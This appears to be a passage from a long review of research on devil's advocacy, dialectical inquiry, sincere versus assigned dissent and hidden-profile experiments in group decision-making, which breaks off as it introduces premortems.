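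The outside-in view is quicker. Planners summarize the plan, then list external factors under six headings: political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental. Everyone speaks once before anyone speaks twice, and the most senior people speak last. The group then picks out the factors that need more work. For the heating grant, a jump in energy prices could increase applications, a disability law might require an alternative to the website, and an early cold spell would leave less time to fix mistakes. The Ministry offers this technique to correct plans that concentrate on what an organization intends to do and neglect what else might happen. The headings prompt people to think about each area, but the group will still miss factors that none of its members know about.

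### Devil's advocacy and token exercises

The Ministry prefers the devil's advocate to be a team member who had little to do with writing the plan, and elsewhere it says that someone from outside the team would be better still. It also advises rotating the role, either between plans or at different points in the planning. This gives more people practice and may stop colleagues from dismissing one person as a habitual pessimist. The advocate should avoid being too adversarial, and neither side should make the criticism personal.

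The Ministry then gives its most important warning about the technique. If people give only "lip service" to the role, they may ignore good objections and become more confident in the plan because it appears to have survived a test. In the heating-grant example, a colleague might spend five minutes at the end of a meeting arguing that the website will crash. The plan would still have all its faults, but they would be harder to raise because the minutes would record that the team had challenged it.

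The Ministry cites no research on how often this happens, though it is plausible. The warning also applies to the self-criticism the Ministry prefers, because a planner who spends ten minutes alone filling in an assumptions check can produce the same false reassurance. One sign of a real challenge is that somebody changed the plan afterwards or gave a specific reason for not changing it.

### The handbook as evidence

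The handbook is expert advice, and the Ministry says it is not a comprehensive academic treatment. It cites research showing that people make errors of judgement. In one experiment on anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting figure, researchers asked some people whether Gandhi was older than 40 when he died and others whether he was older than 80. The first group then guessed a younger age at death. This is evidence that such errors occur, but it does not show that the handbook's techniques reduce them. The footnotes include no test of any technique, whether an assumptions review or a longer procedure for intelligence work such as analysis of competing hypotheses, which compares several explanations against the same evidence.

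Most of the other support comes from history. The Ministry says that in 1940 British and French commanders expected Germany to repeat its 1914 advance through Belgium, and so were unprepared for the main attack through the Ardennes. It blames anchoring and recommends a technique for considering unlikely events, but does not describe anyone using that technique on a similar decision. Nearly all of the handbook's historical examples are failures, and it includes no comparable set of decisions in which commanders relied on past experience and were right, even though the Ministry warns against judging a decision by how it turned out.

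Some of the handbook's examples contain mistakes. It dates the attack on the World Trade Center to 9 September 2001 instead of 11 September, and it describes the 1973 surprise attack on Israel as Egyptian and Jordanian instead of Egyptian and Syrian. These mistakes don't make the techniques any worse, but the handbook includes a procedure for checking the accuracy and reliability of the information behind a document, and it seems that nobody applied it thoroughly to the handbook itself.

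## Experiments on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry

Management researchers have run dozens of studies of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry since the 1970s, so these two techniques have more direct evidence behind them than the military handbooks offer for their own techniques. The researchers argued for years about which of the two was better, largely because they disagreed about what counted as a proper test of dialectical inquiry.

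### Mason's company and Cosier's objection

Richard Mason first tried dialectical inquiry at a company called RMK Abrasives, and in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* he cites the results as evidence that the method exposes assumptions. In *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies*, a doctoral dissertation that reviews this research, Simko (1992) reports that when Mason arrived, two groups of top executives held nearly opposite views of how the company worked. Each view rested on assumptions that nobody had time to test before the decision was due.

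Mason presented both sides to the executives himself. He took the company's ordinary figures, such as its profit and return on investment, and showed that each could support either the plan or the counterplan. A fall in profit, for instance, might mean that a company spends too little on selling its products or makes too many products. The executives had been arguing about the assumptions they used to interpret the figures, though they had thought the argument was about the figures themselves. After the debate they wrote a new plan.

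Ian Mitroff, who later worked with Mason, and James Emshoff turned the method into a longer procedure. Executives listed the assumptions behind their strategies, negated them, looked for new strategies that fitted the negated versions, and then drew up a list of assumptions everyone could accept. They rated each assumption for importance as well as certainty, which fills the gap in the UK Ministry of Defence's three ratings.

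Executives generally liked the method, but the field researchers did not compare it with anything else, so they could not tell whether a long, well-run meeting would have worked just as well. Cosier, Ruble and Aplin (1978), in *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems*, complained that nobody had yet shown that the method produced more effective plans.

Richard Cosier also objected, more specifically, that the critique alone might provide all the benefit. If he was right, an organization could skip the counterplan. A capable colleague can criticize a forty-page strategy in a day or two, but writing a serious alternative might take weeks.

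### Predicting a number from three clues

Cosier and his colleagues wanted controlled experiments, and many of the early ones used multiple-cue prediction tasks, in which a participant uses several pieces of information, called cues, to predict a number. The researcher decides in advance how closely the cues are related to that number.

In one experiment that Simko describes, Cosier and Charles Schwenk asked 96 undergraduates to predict a company's price/earnings ratio, the price of a share divided by the company's earnings per share. The students had three cues, which were the company's ability to pay its short-term bills, how fast it sold its stock, and how much it owed relative to its owners' investment. We can write the general form of such a task as

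answer = (a × cue 1) + (b × cue 2) + (c × cue 3) + random error

The weights a, b and c determine how much each cue matters, and the participant has to work them out. The random error stops anyone from getting every answer right. If the cues explain 60 per cent of the variation in the answers, a participant who knew the exact weights still could not predict the other 40 per cent.

The researchers gave each student one of three kinds of advice. If an expert recommended relying on the company's debts, a student under the expert approach would get only that recommendation. Under devil's advocacy, the student would also read a critique arguing that debt is a poor guide. Under dialectical inquiry, the student would get a second recommendation instead of the critique, perhaps to ignore debt and rely on how fast the company sells its stock.

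Cosier and Schwenk thought devil's advocacy had an advantage here because it did not push students to choose between two contradictory plans. A student who had read only a critique might go back to the data. That explanation is reasonable, but it reveals a problem with the test. The researchers wrote the recommendations, and if both are wrong, a student who picks one will predict badly. A real counterplan might be much better or much worse than theirs.

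In an earlier experiment, 84 MBA students made predictions after receiving either conflicting advice or advice that mostly agreed. They considered the conflicting advice more helpful, but it did not make their predictions more accurate. This is a good reason to be careful with surveys that ask people whether a challenge to their plan was useful.

In a 1982 experiment, Schwenk gave some students both a critique and a counterplan. They and the students who received only the critique did better than those who received only a counterplan or only the expert's advice. This supports Cosier's suspicion that the critique is the useful part. Management researchers Michael Chanin and Jack Shapiro replied that Cosier and Schwenk had removed the criticism from dialectical inquiry. Mason's executives had watched each plan being criticized, while the students in the dialectical inquiry groups had only read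 two proposals. They argued that Schwenk had "reinvented the wheel" by putting the criticism back.

Chanin was also Simko's adviser, so Simko is not a neutral source on this dispute. But Chanin and Shapiro had a point. These experiments are fairly good evidence that a reader gains more from a critique than from a second document with different advice, but they provide little evidence about two groups defending rival plans to each other.

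The tasks also represented strategic decisions poorly. A student predicting a price/earnings ratio knows what the question is, which information matters and what would count as a right answer, while managers deciding whether to close a factory may know none of these. Schweiger and Finger (1984) also found signs that the order in which people received the material could affect their results, and thought this raised serious questions about how earlier researchers had set up both techniques. For example, students who always read the expert's plan first might give it extra weight, whatever came after it.

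In 1981 Cosier defended controlled experiments by asking where medicine would be if it had dismissed all research that did not involve real subjects in real settings. Mitroff replied the next year with a more fundamental objection, that dialectical inquiry was a way for people to discover options nobody had thought of. He conceded that experiments might be the best way to choose among options once the list was reasonably complete. Mitroff had a point, because a prediction task gives people no chance to propose new options and so can't show whether a technique generates them. But Cosier was still right to defend experiments, since the remedy is to design a better one rather than rely on clients' satisfaction.

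### Shops, a charity and a company case

Cosier, Ruble and Aplin had already run an experiment that was closer to business. They asked 108 business undergraduates to run a small shop selling two products. In each of eight rounds, the students set prices and decided how much of each product to sell and which advertising and sales promotions to use. The researchers had placed them in three different markets without telling them. After the second round, some students received a plan and a counterplan, some a plan and a critique, some only an expert's plan, and the rest no advice.

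The researchers measured success in profit. Students who received a critique earned more than those with a counterplan or an expert's plan in all three markets, and more than those without advice in two of the three. This is one of the better results for devil's advocacy because nobody had to judge whether a decision sounded sensible. But these students, too, read the arguments without debating them, and an eight-round game for one player is very different from setting a company's strategy.

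Cosier and Aplin also recruited working planners from the charity network United Way of America. They mailed each planner a case and a committee report in one of the three formats, and asked for a plan. Judges gave the most consistently low ratings to the plans from the dialectical-inquiry group, which they thought avoided risk too much. This could be a real weakness of the method, since someone who reads two opposite recommendations may settle for a cautious compromise. Simko wasn't surprised, because each planner had worked alone and had nobody to argue with.

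For *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, Schwenk gave people a case about a company and varied the way they received advice. Some read it and others watched it on videotape, while a control group had no help. The results were mixed:

- People who read a devil's advocate's critique came up with more strategic alternatives than those who read an expert's report or a plan and counterplan.
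- The same people came up with fewer alternatives for individual functions of the business, such as marketing or production, than the control group did. So did those who watched the expert or the dialectical inquiry on videotape.
- Devil's advocacy reduced the expert report's influence on people's final recommendations, and dialectical inquiry did not.

Criticism does not necessarily make people more inventive in every way. A critique of a company's decision to expand abroad, for example, may lead its managers to consider other directions for the business but distract them from the options for running its factories. The third result is the most encouraging for anyone worried that a senior expert's opinion will settle the matter, because in this experiment the critique reduced the expert's influence and a second plan did not.

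### Groups that had to argue

David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan came closer to Mason's idea in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision-Making* (1986). They had groups of MBA students analyse a business case using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus. The students took part in the argument instead of reading one that somebody else had written.

Suppose a dialectical-inquiry group is given the case of a furniture maker whose sales are falling. One half of the group proposes opening shops in three more cities and writes down its assumption that people want to sit on a sofa before they buy it. The other half receives this in writing and has to negate the assumption. If people will buy a sofa they have never sat on, the company might do better to close some shops and spend the money on a website and free returns. The two halves then debate their plans before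 the group decides.

In a devil's-advocacy group, the second half of the members would attack the proposal without offering an alternative. They might ask for evidence that people want to try a sofa before buying it, and whether the company could pay the rent if sales kept falling. A consensus group would simply discuss the case.

Management educators and researchers then judged the groups' final recommendations and the assumptions supporting them. Simko reports that groups using either form of structured conflict produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry was also better than devil's advocacy at revealing assumptions, which Mason had designed it to do.

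Members of the consensus groups, however, reported more satisfaction, more desire to keep working with their groups and greater acceptance of their groups' decisions, even though the other groups made better decisions. Lower acceptance would matter a great deal in a company, where the people who lost the argument over a decision may have to carry it out.

*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) used the same experimental design to test whether groups did better than their members could have done alone. Groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made significantly better recommendations than their best individual members, and the dialectical-inquiry groups also produced significantly better assumptions. Consensus groups did not differ significantly from their best members on either measure. If a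 consensus group does no better than its best member, a manager could consult that person instead of the group. However, managers often do not know who that person is, and it may not be the one who talks most.

### Middle managers and repeated use

An obvious objection to these results is that the participants were MBA students rather than people who run companies. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) repeated the comparison with fast-advancing middle managers who were involved in strategic planning. The managers used their approach more than once, to show what difference experience made.

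The main results were similar. Conflict groups made significantly better decisions than consensus groups. Their members reported re-evaluating their own assumptions and recommendations more, but accepted their groups' decisions less. The researchers found no differences between dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, so dialectical inquiry's 1986 advantage with assumptions did not reappear.

As the groups gained experience, they made better decisions, did more critical re-evaluation, reacted more favourably and took less time to decide. This is a reason not to abandon a technique just because the first attempt was slow and awkward. But Schweiger and colleagues found these gains across all three approaches, including consensus, so the managers may have been learning how to work together or analyse a case as much as how to argue. The more favourable reactions also don't show that the conflict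 groups ended up as content as the consensus groups.

This is probably the best single experiment on whether structured conflict helps people who plan for a living. The participants were real managers, and it compared the techniques with free discussion, which most organizations would otherwise use. Many of the earlier experiments compared the techniques with one expert's advice, and it is easier to improve on a single unquestioned opinion.

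### Which technique is better?

By the late 1980s, supporters of each technique had results to cite. Schwenk (1989) tried to settle the dispute by combining the existing studies statistically in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, and reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies. According to Simko, Schwenk concluded that neither technique was better for introducing conflict into strategic decisions. This persuaded Simko to leave devil's advocacy out of his own experiments and concentrate on improving dialectical inquiry.

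A meta-analysis converts the results of different studies into a common unit, usually the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. A difference of 0.3 on this scale (an illustration, not Schwenk's result) would mean that a randomly chosen group that used a technique would score better than a randomly chosen group that did not about 58 times in 100. That advantage could be worth having on an important decision, but it would be too small to notice from watching a few meetings. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, a researcher would need about 175 groups in each condition.

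Combining studies does not solve the problem Chanin and Shapiro raised. If one researcher's dialectical inquiry is two sheets of paper and another's is an hour of debate, the average of their results does not describe the effect of either procedure. Fjermestad, reviewing the field thirty years later, concluded that it mattered whether participants took an active or a passive part.

The results also tend to match the researchers' views. Mason and Mitroff invented dialectical inquiry and reported good results with it in companies. Cosier and Schwenk doubted it, and in their experiments devil's advocacy usually did better. Chanin and Shapiro favored dialectical inquiry and reported that it beat devil's advocacy in their business games. This pattern need not involve dishonesty, since each camp built dialectical inquiry in its own way and chose tasks that suited its idea of planning. But it makes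 confirmations from within a camp less persuasive and gives more weight to Schweiger's experiments, in which both techniques beat consensus and neither beat the other by much.

### A business game with different results

Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, repeated the 1986 experiment but had participants run a company in a computer simulation called the Executive Game instead of analysing a case. Sixteen groups of four business undergraduates played over a semester, and eight groups of four experienced managers played in a single day. The groups used dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus, or had no assigned approach.

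Dialectical-inquiry groups spent significantly more on factories and on research and development than the other groups. Both they and the devil's-advocacy groups were more satisfied than consensus groups with how they had planned, the opposite of what Schweiger's team had found. Chanin and Simko say that both students and managers found dialectical inquiry exhilarating, especially the debate.

The spending is hard to interpret. Chanin and Simko treated it as a sign of long-term thinking, since factories and research increase what a company in the game can produce and earn later. But a company can also build too many factories. The researchers criticized case studies for relying on judges' opinions, yet in this paper they measured what the groups spent, not how much their companies made.

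Each approach also had only four groups of students and two groups of managers. With four student groups per approach, the researchers could reliably detect only a very large difference, of roughly two standard deviations or more. Experiments this small produce a significant result mainly when the effect is very large or when chance has exaggerated it. The finding on satisfaction is a useful warning against assuming that people always dislike structured conflict, but it is not strong enough to overturn the results from the case studies.

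Chanin and Simko also proposed a variation called dialectical exchange. Each half of a team develops a plan and its assumptions, then argues for the other half's recommendations. In the furniture example, the people who wanted more shops would have to argue for the website. This should make it harder for them to defend a plan just because it is theirs.

For his dissertation, Simko tested dialectical exchange, the variation in which groups swap plans, on undergraduates, MBA students and managers, again with a business simulation. The measures this time included return on investment and unit cost. Both dialectical inquiry and dialectical exchange outperformed consensus. There was little significant difference in performance between the two, but groups that swapped plans perceived significantly less conflict. This is promising because a team might keep most of the benefit of an argument with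 less bad feeling. But the technique's inventors obtained this result themselves, so an organization trying the technique should treat it as an experiment.

### Groups that met through computers

Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, compared the two techniques with the expert approach in groups that met either in person or through computers. Groups using devil's advocacy developed and considered more solutions to a case problem than groups using either of the other approaches, and chose a better recommendation. Schwenk's earlier meta-analysis had appeared to favour neither technique over the other.

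Groups that met by computer considered more solutions than groups that met in person, but needed more rounds of voting to agree. Their members were more satisfied with the process and equally satisfied with the decision. A team that works remotely can therefore use devil's advocacy, though it should allow extra time to decide.

Dialectical inquiry has done less well online. In *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches*, Fjermestad reports that online groups using it made decisions no more effective than those of groups using a constructive form of consensus. *Group strategic decision making*, by Fjermestad, Czech and colleagues, reports the same finding, but the two papers describe such similar experiments that they may not be independent. Participants posted messages and read them later instead of meeting live, and delayed replies probably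 weaken a debate. In his 2019 review, Fjermestad still thought there were too few studies involving technology to generalize, and called for more work on virtual teams.

Researchers have since begun using AI agents as devil's advocates. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), this work has concentrated on tasks with verifiable answers, much as the prediction experiments of the 1970s and 1980s did.

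### Better decisions that people like less

How the two techniques affect satisfaction depends on what they are compared with. When Schwenk compared them with an expert's report in his experiment with videotapes, people were more satisfied with the process if they had received a critique or a counterplan. When Schweiger's teams compared them with free discussion, people were less satisfied or accepted the decision less. This makes sense because most people would rather hear two sides than take one expert's word, but they would also rather talk a problem over with colleagues than have those colleagues attack their ideas.

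In another experiment, Schwenk and Cosier found that high-consensus groups generally performed better, and that devil's advocacy lowered members' desire to work together. The first finding suggests that agreement isn't necessarily a bad sign. Groups sometimes agree because the answer is fairly clear. A leader who treats every easy agreement as groupthink will waste time re-examining sound decisions, and may annoy the people who made them.

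Amason and Schweiger (1994), in *Resolving the Paradox of Conflict, Strategic Decision Making, and Organizational Performance*, argue that an organization needs several things from a strategic decision and that conflict is central to why they are hard to achieve together. They treat conflict as having more than one dimension. For example, two managers can disagree about whether customers will buy a sofa online and still respect each other. If one of them believes the other is trying to take over the sales department, they have a different kind of conflict, which evidence about sofa sales will not resolve.

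It is not clear how large this drawback would be outside the laboratory. Simko points out that a student who says she does not want to work with her group again may be thinking of them as classmates, and knows the course will soon be over. Managers cannot leave so easily. They might try harder to repair a quarrel, or they might resent it for years. An experiment that ends the same day can't show which would happen, or whether people who accept a decision less carry it out less well.

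An organization might reduce the ill feeling that criticism causes by separating the people who criticize a plan from the people who have to carry it out. In the case experiments, the same few people proposed, criticized and chose plans. Planners may still dislike outside red teamers, but they do not have to keep working with them afterward.

### What applies to a real strategy

Schweiger's managers also made better decisions with structured conflict, so the use of students is less of a problem than it first appears. The tasks are a bigger problem. Simko thinks a team can exhaust a typical case in a few hours at most, and everyone knows the discussion will then end. Real strategists have to live with earlier decisions, and the people who proposed those decisions may have built their careers on them.

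The case also gives participants all the information they need. Schweiger and Sandberg acknowledged this limitation, and noted that in most strategic decisions people have to learn what information they need and where to find it. The planners of the Arnhem landing, for example, overlooked a useful ferry. A business-school case about Arnhem would probably mention the ferry, and a devil's advocate would only have to notice it, but in 1944 nobody had put all the relevant facts into one document. The experiments therefore test how well people argue about information they already have, and are much weaker evidence about whether critics will find missing information.

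Another weakness is how researchers measured quality. In the case studies, judges rated the recommendations, which were never tested in a real company. Judges may favour answers that state their assumptions clearly, and dialectical inquiry makes people state their assumptions, so some of its advantage could come from clearer presentation. The shop experiment and the business simulations avoid this problem by using profits and other simulated results, but the players succeed by discovering rules that a programmer wrote. A real market has no such rules, and competitors change their behaviour in ways that a programmer would not have anticipated.

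Fjermestad also observes that leaders were clearly involved in the case and field studies but are missing from the experiments. This could help explain why the two kinds of research disagree. When Mason debated both plans in front of the top executives of RMK Abrasives, they had the authority to adopt the result. A group of four students has no chief executive who has already announced the plan publicly. Chanin and Simko doubted that many people in companies would be willing to contradict a plan completely, even though their own participants had enjoyed doing so in a game.

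A critic's sincerity may also matter. In an experiment with 201 employees and managers, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found that real disagreement within a group did more than devil's advocacy to prevent a one-sided search for information.

These limitations make it unwise to expect the same improvement in a boardroom that Schweiger's teams found in the laboratory. The experiments are still the best available evidence that a structured argument can improve a plan, and those with managers make it harder to dismiss the result as limited to students.

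For an organization with one draft plan and a few hours to spare, devil's advocacy is the sensible choice. It takes less work than dialectical inquiry, and the experiments have not consistently shown a benefit from adding a counterplan. Dialectical inquiry makes more sense in the situation Mason found at RMK Abrasives, where two groups of executives already wanted different things and the counterplan had sincere supporters who knew it well.

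## Experiments on assigned and sincere dissent

The executives at RMK Abrasives believed in the plans they defended, whereas the critics in most later experiments opposed a plan because a researcher had told them to. If criticism helps only through its arguments, this difference doesn't matter, and an organization can assign any capable colleague to be the critic. But if people think harder when the critic sincerely disagrees with them, the organization has to find someone who does.

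### The same script, sincere or assigned

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, separated the effect of a critic's sincerity from the effect of the argument by giving sincere and assigned critics the same words. She and her colleagues published two such experiments in 2001, and she describes both in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

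In the first study, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for an injured person's pain and suffering, choosing from eight bands that ran from under $75,000 to over $525,000. Everyone initially favoured less than $150,000. Each participant then saw votes and arguments that appeared to come from the other three people but that the researchers had written in advance.

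Some participants learned that all three of the others agreed with them. The rest learned that two agreed and one wanted a high award. Some of them believed this was her real opinion, and others believed the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted how many were the participant's own rather than paraphrases of what others had written, and noted which side each one favoured.

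People who faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides fairly evenly. People who faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting the low award they had already chosen, and Nemeth believes they were convincing themselves that they had been right. A critic might argue, for example, that the victim will need care for twenty years. Someone who thinks the critic believes this may wonder if it is true, but someone who sees it as part of an exercise may just look for a rebuttal and end up with another reason to keep the award low.

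This could easily happen when an organization stages a debate about a plan it has already chosen. But Nemeth reports only that the assigned critic produced more one-sided thinking than the sincere one. She does not report how participants who faced the assigned critic compared with those who met no dissent, so she has not shown that a devil's advocate is worse than no critic. The case also had no correct award, so more balanced thinking may not have led to a better decision.

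### A devil's advocate who believes the argument

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested an obvious remedy, which is to appoint a devil's advocate who agrees with the objections. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice of the researchers typed the dissenter's comments from a script. In one condition, the dissenter simply disagreed. In the other three, the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate, and the participants knew that she believed her arguments, knew that she believed the opposite, or did not know her view. Participants then listed as many solutions as they could, and the researchers rated their quality.

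Only the people who had faced the sincere dissenter came up with more solutions, and their solutions were also more creative. What the devil's advocate believed, and whether anyone knew it, made no difference. Asking her to play the role removed the benefit even when everyone knew that she believed what she was arguing.

Nemeth suggests that a role-player does not show the courage of a real dissenter, and that nobody can change the position of someone who is playing a part. She makes a similar point in a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. The second explanation fits an advocate who is pretending better than one who believes the argument. Perhaps the participants thought the believing advocate would have given way by the third round if nobody had asked her to continue. Someone who keeps objecting for eight rounds without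 being asked shows how much the problem worries her.

This result is a problem for red teams, whose members are always asked to look for faults. Nemeth groups red teaming with the role-playing methods that often lack authenticity, although she means teams that compete to defeat each other. A sponsor can reduce the problem by asking a red team whether the plan will work and leaving it free to answer yes, so that its members don't have to argue for views they don't hold. Nemeth describes which participants did better but not by how much, so a sponsor cannot tell from her account how much improvement to expect.

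### Real disagreement among employees and managers

The experiment with 201 employees and managers in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) was less tightly controlled than Nemeth's but closer to an ordinary meeting. Participants were put into groups of three based on the option each privately preferred. In some groups all three preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy.

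The experiment tested whether groups would look mainly for information that supported the option they already preferred. A committee that likes a particular supplier, for example, might ask for its testimonials but never ask about complaints. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did, and the groups' confidence helped to explain why. When three people arrive with the same preference, each takes the others' agreement as confirmation and sees little need to look for evidence against it.

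The dissenters in these groups chose their own arguments, so they may have helped because they made different or better points, not because they were sincere. Nemeth's scripts rule out this explanation, but her participants read comments on a screen and never argued with a live opponent. Neither experiment has the other's weakness, so their agreement is more persuasive than either result alone.

### Hidden profiles

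A critic may also help a group by getting its members to mention facts that the others don't have. Psychologists study this with a hidden-profile task, which divides the facts among members so that each member's share favours a worse option. The group can identify the best option only by pooling what its members know.

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates, with ten facts about each. The researchers divided up the facts about candidates A and C as follows, and treated B and D like A.

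| | Candidate A | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|
| Facts all three members have | 4 strengths | 1 strength, 3 weaknesses |
| Extra facts each member has alone | 2 weaknesses | 2 strengths |
| What each member sees | 4 strengths, 2 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 3 weaknesses |
| All the facts together | 4 strengths, 6 weaknesses | 7 strengths, 3 weaknesses |

C is clearly the best candidate, but most members will start out preferring A, B or D. If they begin with a vote, they will probably choose one of those three. Discussion may not help, because three people can mention A's strengths but only one can mention any one of its weaknesses.

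The students memorized their facts, wrote down which candidate they preferred and then talked without notes. They knew that each of them had some unique information and that one candidate was best. All 19 groups that had received the complete facts chose C. The others did much worse, and their success depended on whether they had disagreed at the start:

- When all three members preferred the same wrong candidate, 2 of 28 groups (7 per cent) chose C.
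- When they disagreed but nobody preferred C, 12 of 46 groups (26 per cent) chose C.
- When they disagreed and one member preferred C, 26 of 42 groups (62 per cent) chose C.

Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71 per cent of the facts, while groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54 per cent. One unanimous group picked its candidate without mentioning a single fact.

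The benefit of a dissenter who is right is well supported here, but the benefit of one who is wrong is less certain, because the difference between 7 and 26 per cent only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044). In the first hidden-profile experiment, in 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus had found no benefit from disagreement. Groups that they had tried to divide solved the problem 12 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for groups meant to agree. Schulz-Hardt's team points out that members' preferences matched what Stasser and Titus had intended in at most 15 of 57 groups, so many of the "divided" groups may not have been divided. This is a good explanation, but it would be more convincing if other researchers repeated the pilot experiment.

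Wider research supports the idea that groups do better when they pool their information. A meta-analysis of 25 years of research, cited by Nicholson et al. (2021), found a correlation of 0.56 between how much unique information groups pooled and how good their decisions were. That is a strong correlation for this kind of research, though some groups may be better at both pooling information and making decisions.

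### A devil's advocate in a murder mystery

*Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) tested devil's advocacy on the same kind of problem, a murder mystery by Stasser in which different people held different clues. Some groups discussed it freely. In the others, one member had instructions to question assumptions, probe the others' reasoning and encourage them to think differently (Roberto, 2012, *Devil's Advocates*).

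The groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions but had more personal conflict. Waddell and his co-authors warn that the conflict could make a good decision harder to carry out, and they recommend the technique only for teams already used to constructive criticism. They also expect it to help less when the best option is more deeply hidden.

*Creating contrarian teams*, an extract in Business Standard from a book on group decisions, suggests why a devil's advocate might help. People often withhold facts that contradict what everyone else seems to think, and a devil's advocate has permission to mention them. The extract nevertheless describes the research on devil's advocacy in small groups as mixed. Roberto and his colleagues did not watch their advocates at work, so they could not say whether the advocates revealed their own clues, drew out other people's, or just kept the group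 from deciding too soon.

### Why an assigned critic can still be worth having

Waddell's team had no groups with a sincere dissenter, so their result is consistent with those of Nemeth and Schulz-Hardt. An assigned critic can be better than no opposition and still worse than someone who really disagrees. The experiments on managers that favoured structured conflict over consensus also fit this ranking. Schwenk's meta-analysis can't show whether sincere dissent works better than assigned dissent, because it compared two techniques that both rely on assigned opposition.

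Nemeth's devil's advocates did not improve people's solutions, while Waddell's improved the group's answer. This may be because the critics had different jobs. Nemeth's argued for a fixed position, which gave the others something to rebut. Waddell's had a broader role that included asking questions, and a question such as "Does anyone know where the gardener was at nine?" can bring out a clue whether or not the person asking has any doubts. If this is right, an organization that has only an assigned critic should have that person ask what is missing instead of arguing for the opposite plan. Roberto reports from other research that devil's advocates do better when they get people to explore new options than when they only find flaws in existing ones.

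An organization can also combine assigned and sincere dissent. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups of three repeatedly divide money between two alternatives to study escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep putting money into something that is losing. Escalation fell in groups whose members really disagreed and that also had an assigned devil's advocate. This is some reason to doubt that a formal role always spoils sincere dissent, as it did in Nemeth's second experiment. Perhaps the procedure ensured that groups discussed a disagreement their members already had. Less escalation is not always better, though, since keeping an investment that has lost money sometimes makes sense.

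Nemeth's and Schulz-Hardt's groups published these direct comparisons between 2001 and 2009, before psychologists routinely repeated well-known experiments with larger samples. Nemeth's test of a devil's advocate who believed the position they argued would be especially worth repeating, because the result is surprising and important to anyone setting up a red team.

### Choosing people who disagree

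A sponsor can borrow a step from the pilot experiment by asking each candidate for the red team, before anyone discusses the plan, to write down privately whether they would adopt it and what they would do instead. The sponsor then includes at least one person who would reject the plan. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that this works only if an organization can choose a group for a particular decision and find out people's views beforehand. A red team formed for a single plan can meet these conditions, which a permanent board usually cannot.

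A single dissenter may influence a group's choice as much as disagreement among all its members. In the pilot experiment, groups with one dissenter chose C 44 per cent of the time, and groups in which all three members disagreed chose it 43 per cent of the time. The researchers still recommend a wider spread of opinion in real organizations, because a lone dissenter there may keep quiet and having more opinions makes it more likely that one of them is right.

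Being right matters a lot, so a sponsor should not pick people just for being contrary. For the heating-grant plan, a caseworker who opposes closing the paper form because she has spent ten winters on the phone with applicants would be a better choice than a colleague who opposes every change. How people dissent may matter too. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) describes research on 120 student teams and 41 teams at a financial company, and concludes that it helps to have at least one emotionally intelligent member who is willing to dissent.

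### When dissenters are scarce or partisan

Sometimes everyone qualified to review a plan agrees with it, perhaps because it is good. An organization can look for outside critics, but it can't order someone to hold a different opinion. For this situation, Nemeth recommends having someone spend several days writing out why the decision is wrong and then answer questions about it. In the Behavioral Scientist interview, she calls this about as close as one can get to having a real dissenter. It is more serious than ten minutes of devil's advocacy at the end of a meeting, but her second experiment is a reason to doubt that it would work as well as sincere dissent.

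Sincere dissenters may also be partisan, as critics said of Team B, a panel of sincere dissenters that reviewed American intelligence on the Soviet Union in 1976. A defender of such panels could cite *Minority Influence Theory*, a review of research on dissent, which argues that dissenters stimulate better thinking even when they are wrong. The pilot experiment gives this claim some support. But the students in it all wanted to find the best pilot, and they could win a prize only if their group found him. A dissenter who wants a rival programme cancelled has a reason to leave out inconvenient facts, and these experiments did not test what happens when dissenters have such a motive.

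A sponsor can limit the damage by asking critics to declare their interests and to give evidence that others can check. Appointing two dissenters who want different things would also help, since each has a reason to expose what the other leaves out.

The Catholic Church dropped the traditional post of devil's advocate in 1983, but it later asked the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had already called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against her sainthood. The Church heard his argument and judged it irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that he made the Church examine the evidence more carefully, but she offers no evidence that he did.

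## Tests of premortems, competing hypotheses and AI critics

An organization that can't find a sincere dissenter can still change how it asks for objections. In a premortem, everyone has to imagine that the plan has failed and explain why. In analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst compares several explanations of the same evidence instead of building a case for one. More recently, researchers have had language models play devil's advocate to human groups. Controlled tests of all three have had very different results.

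### How a premortem works

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, gives the procedure in a short article for managers:

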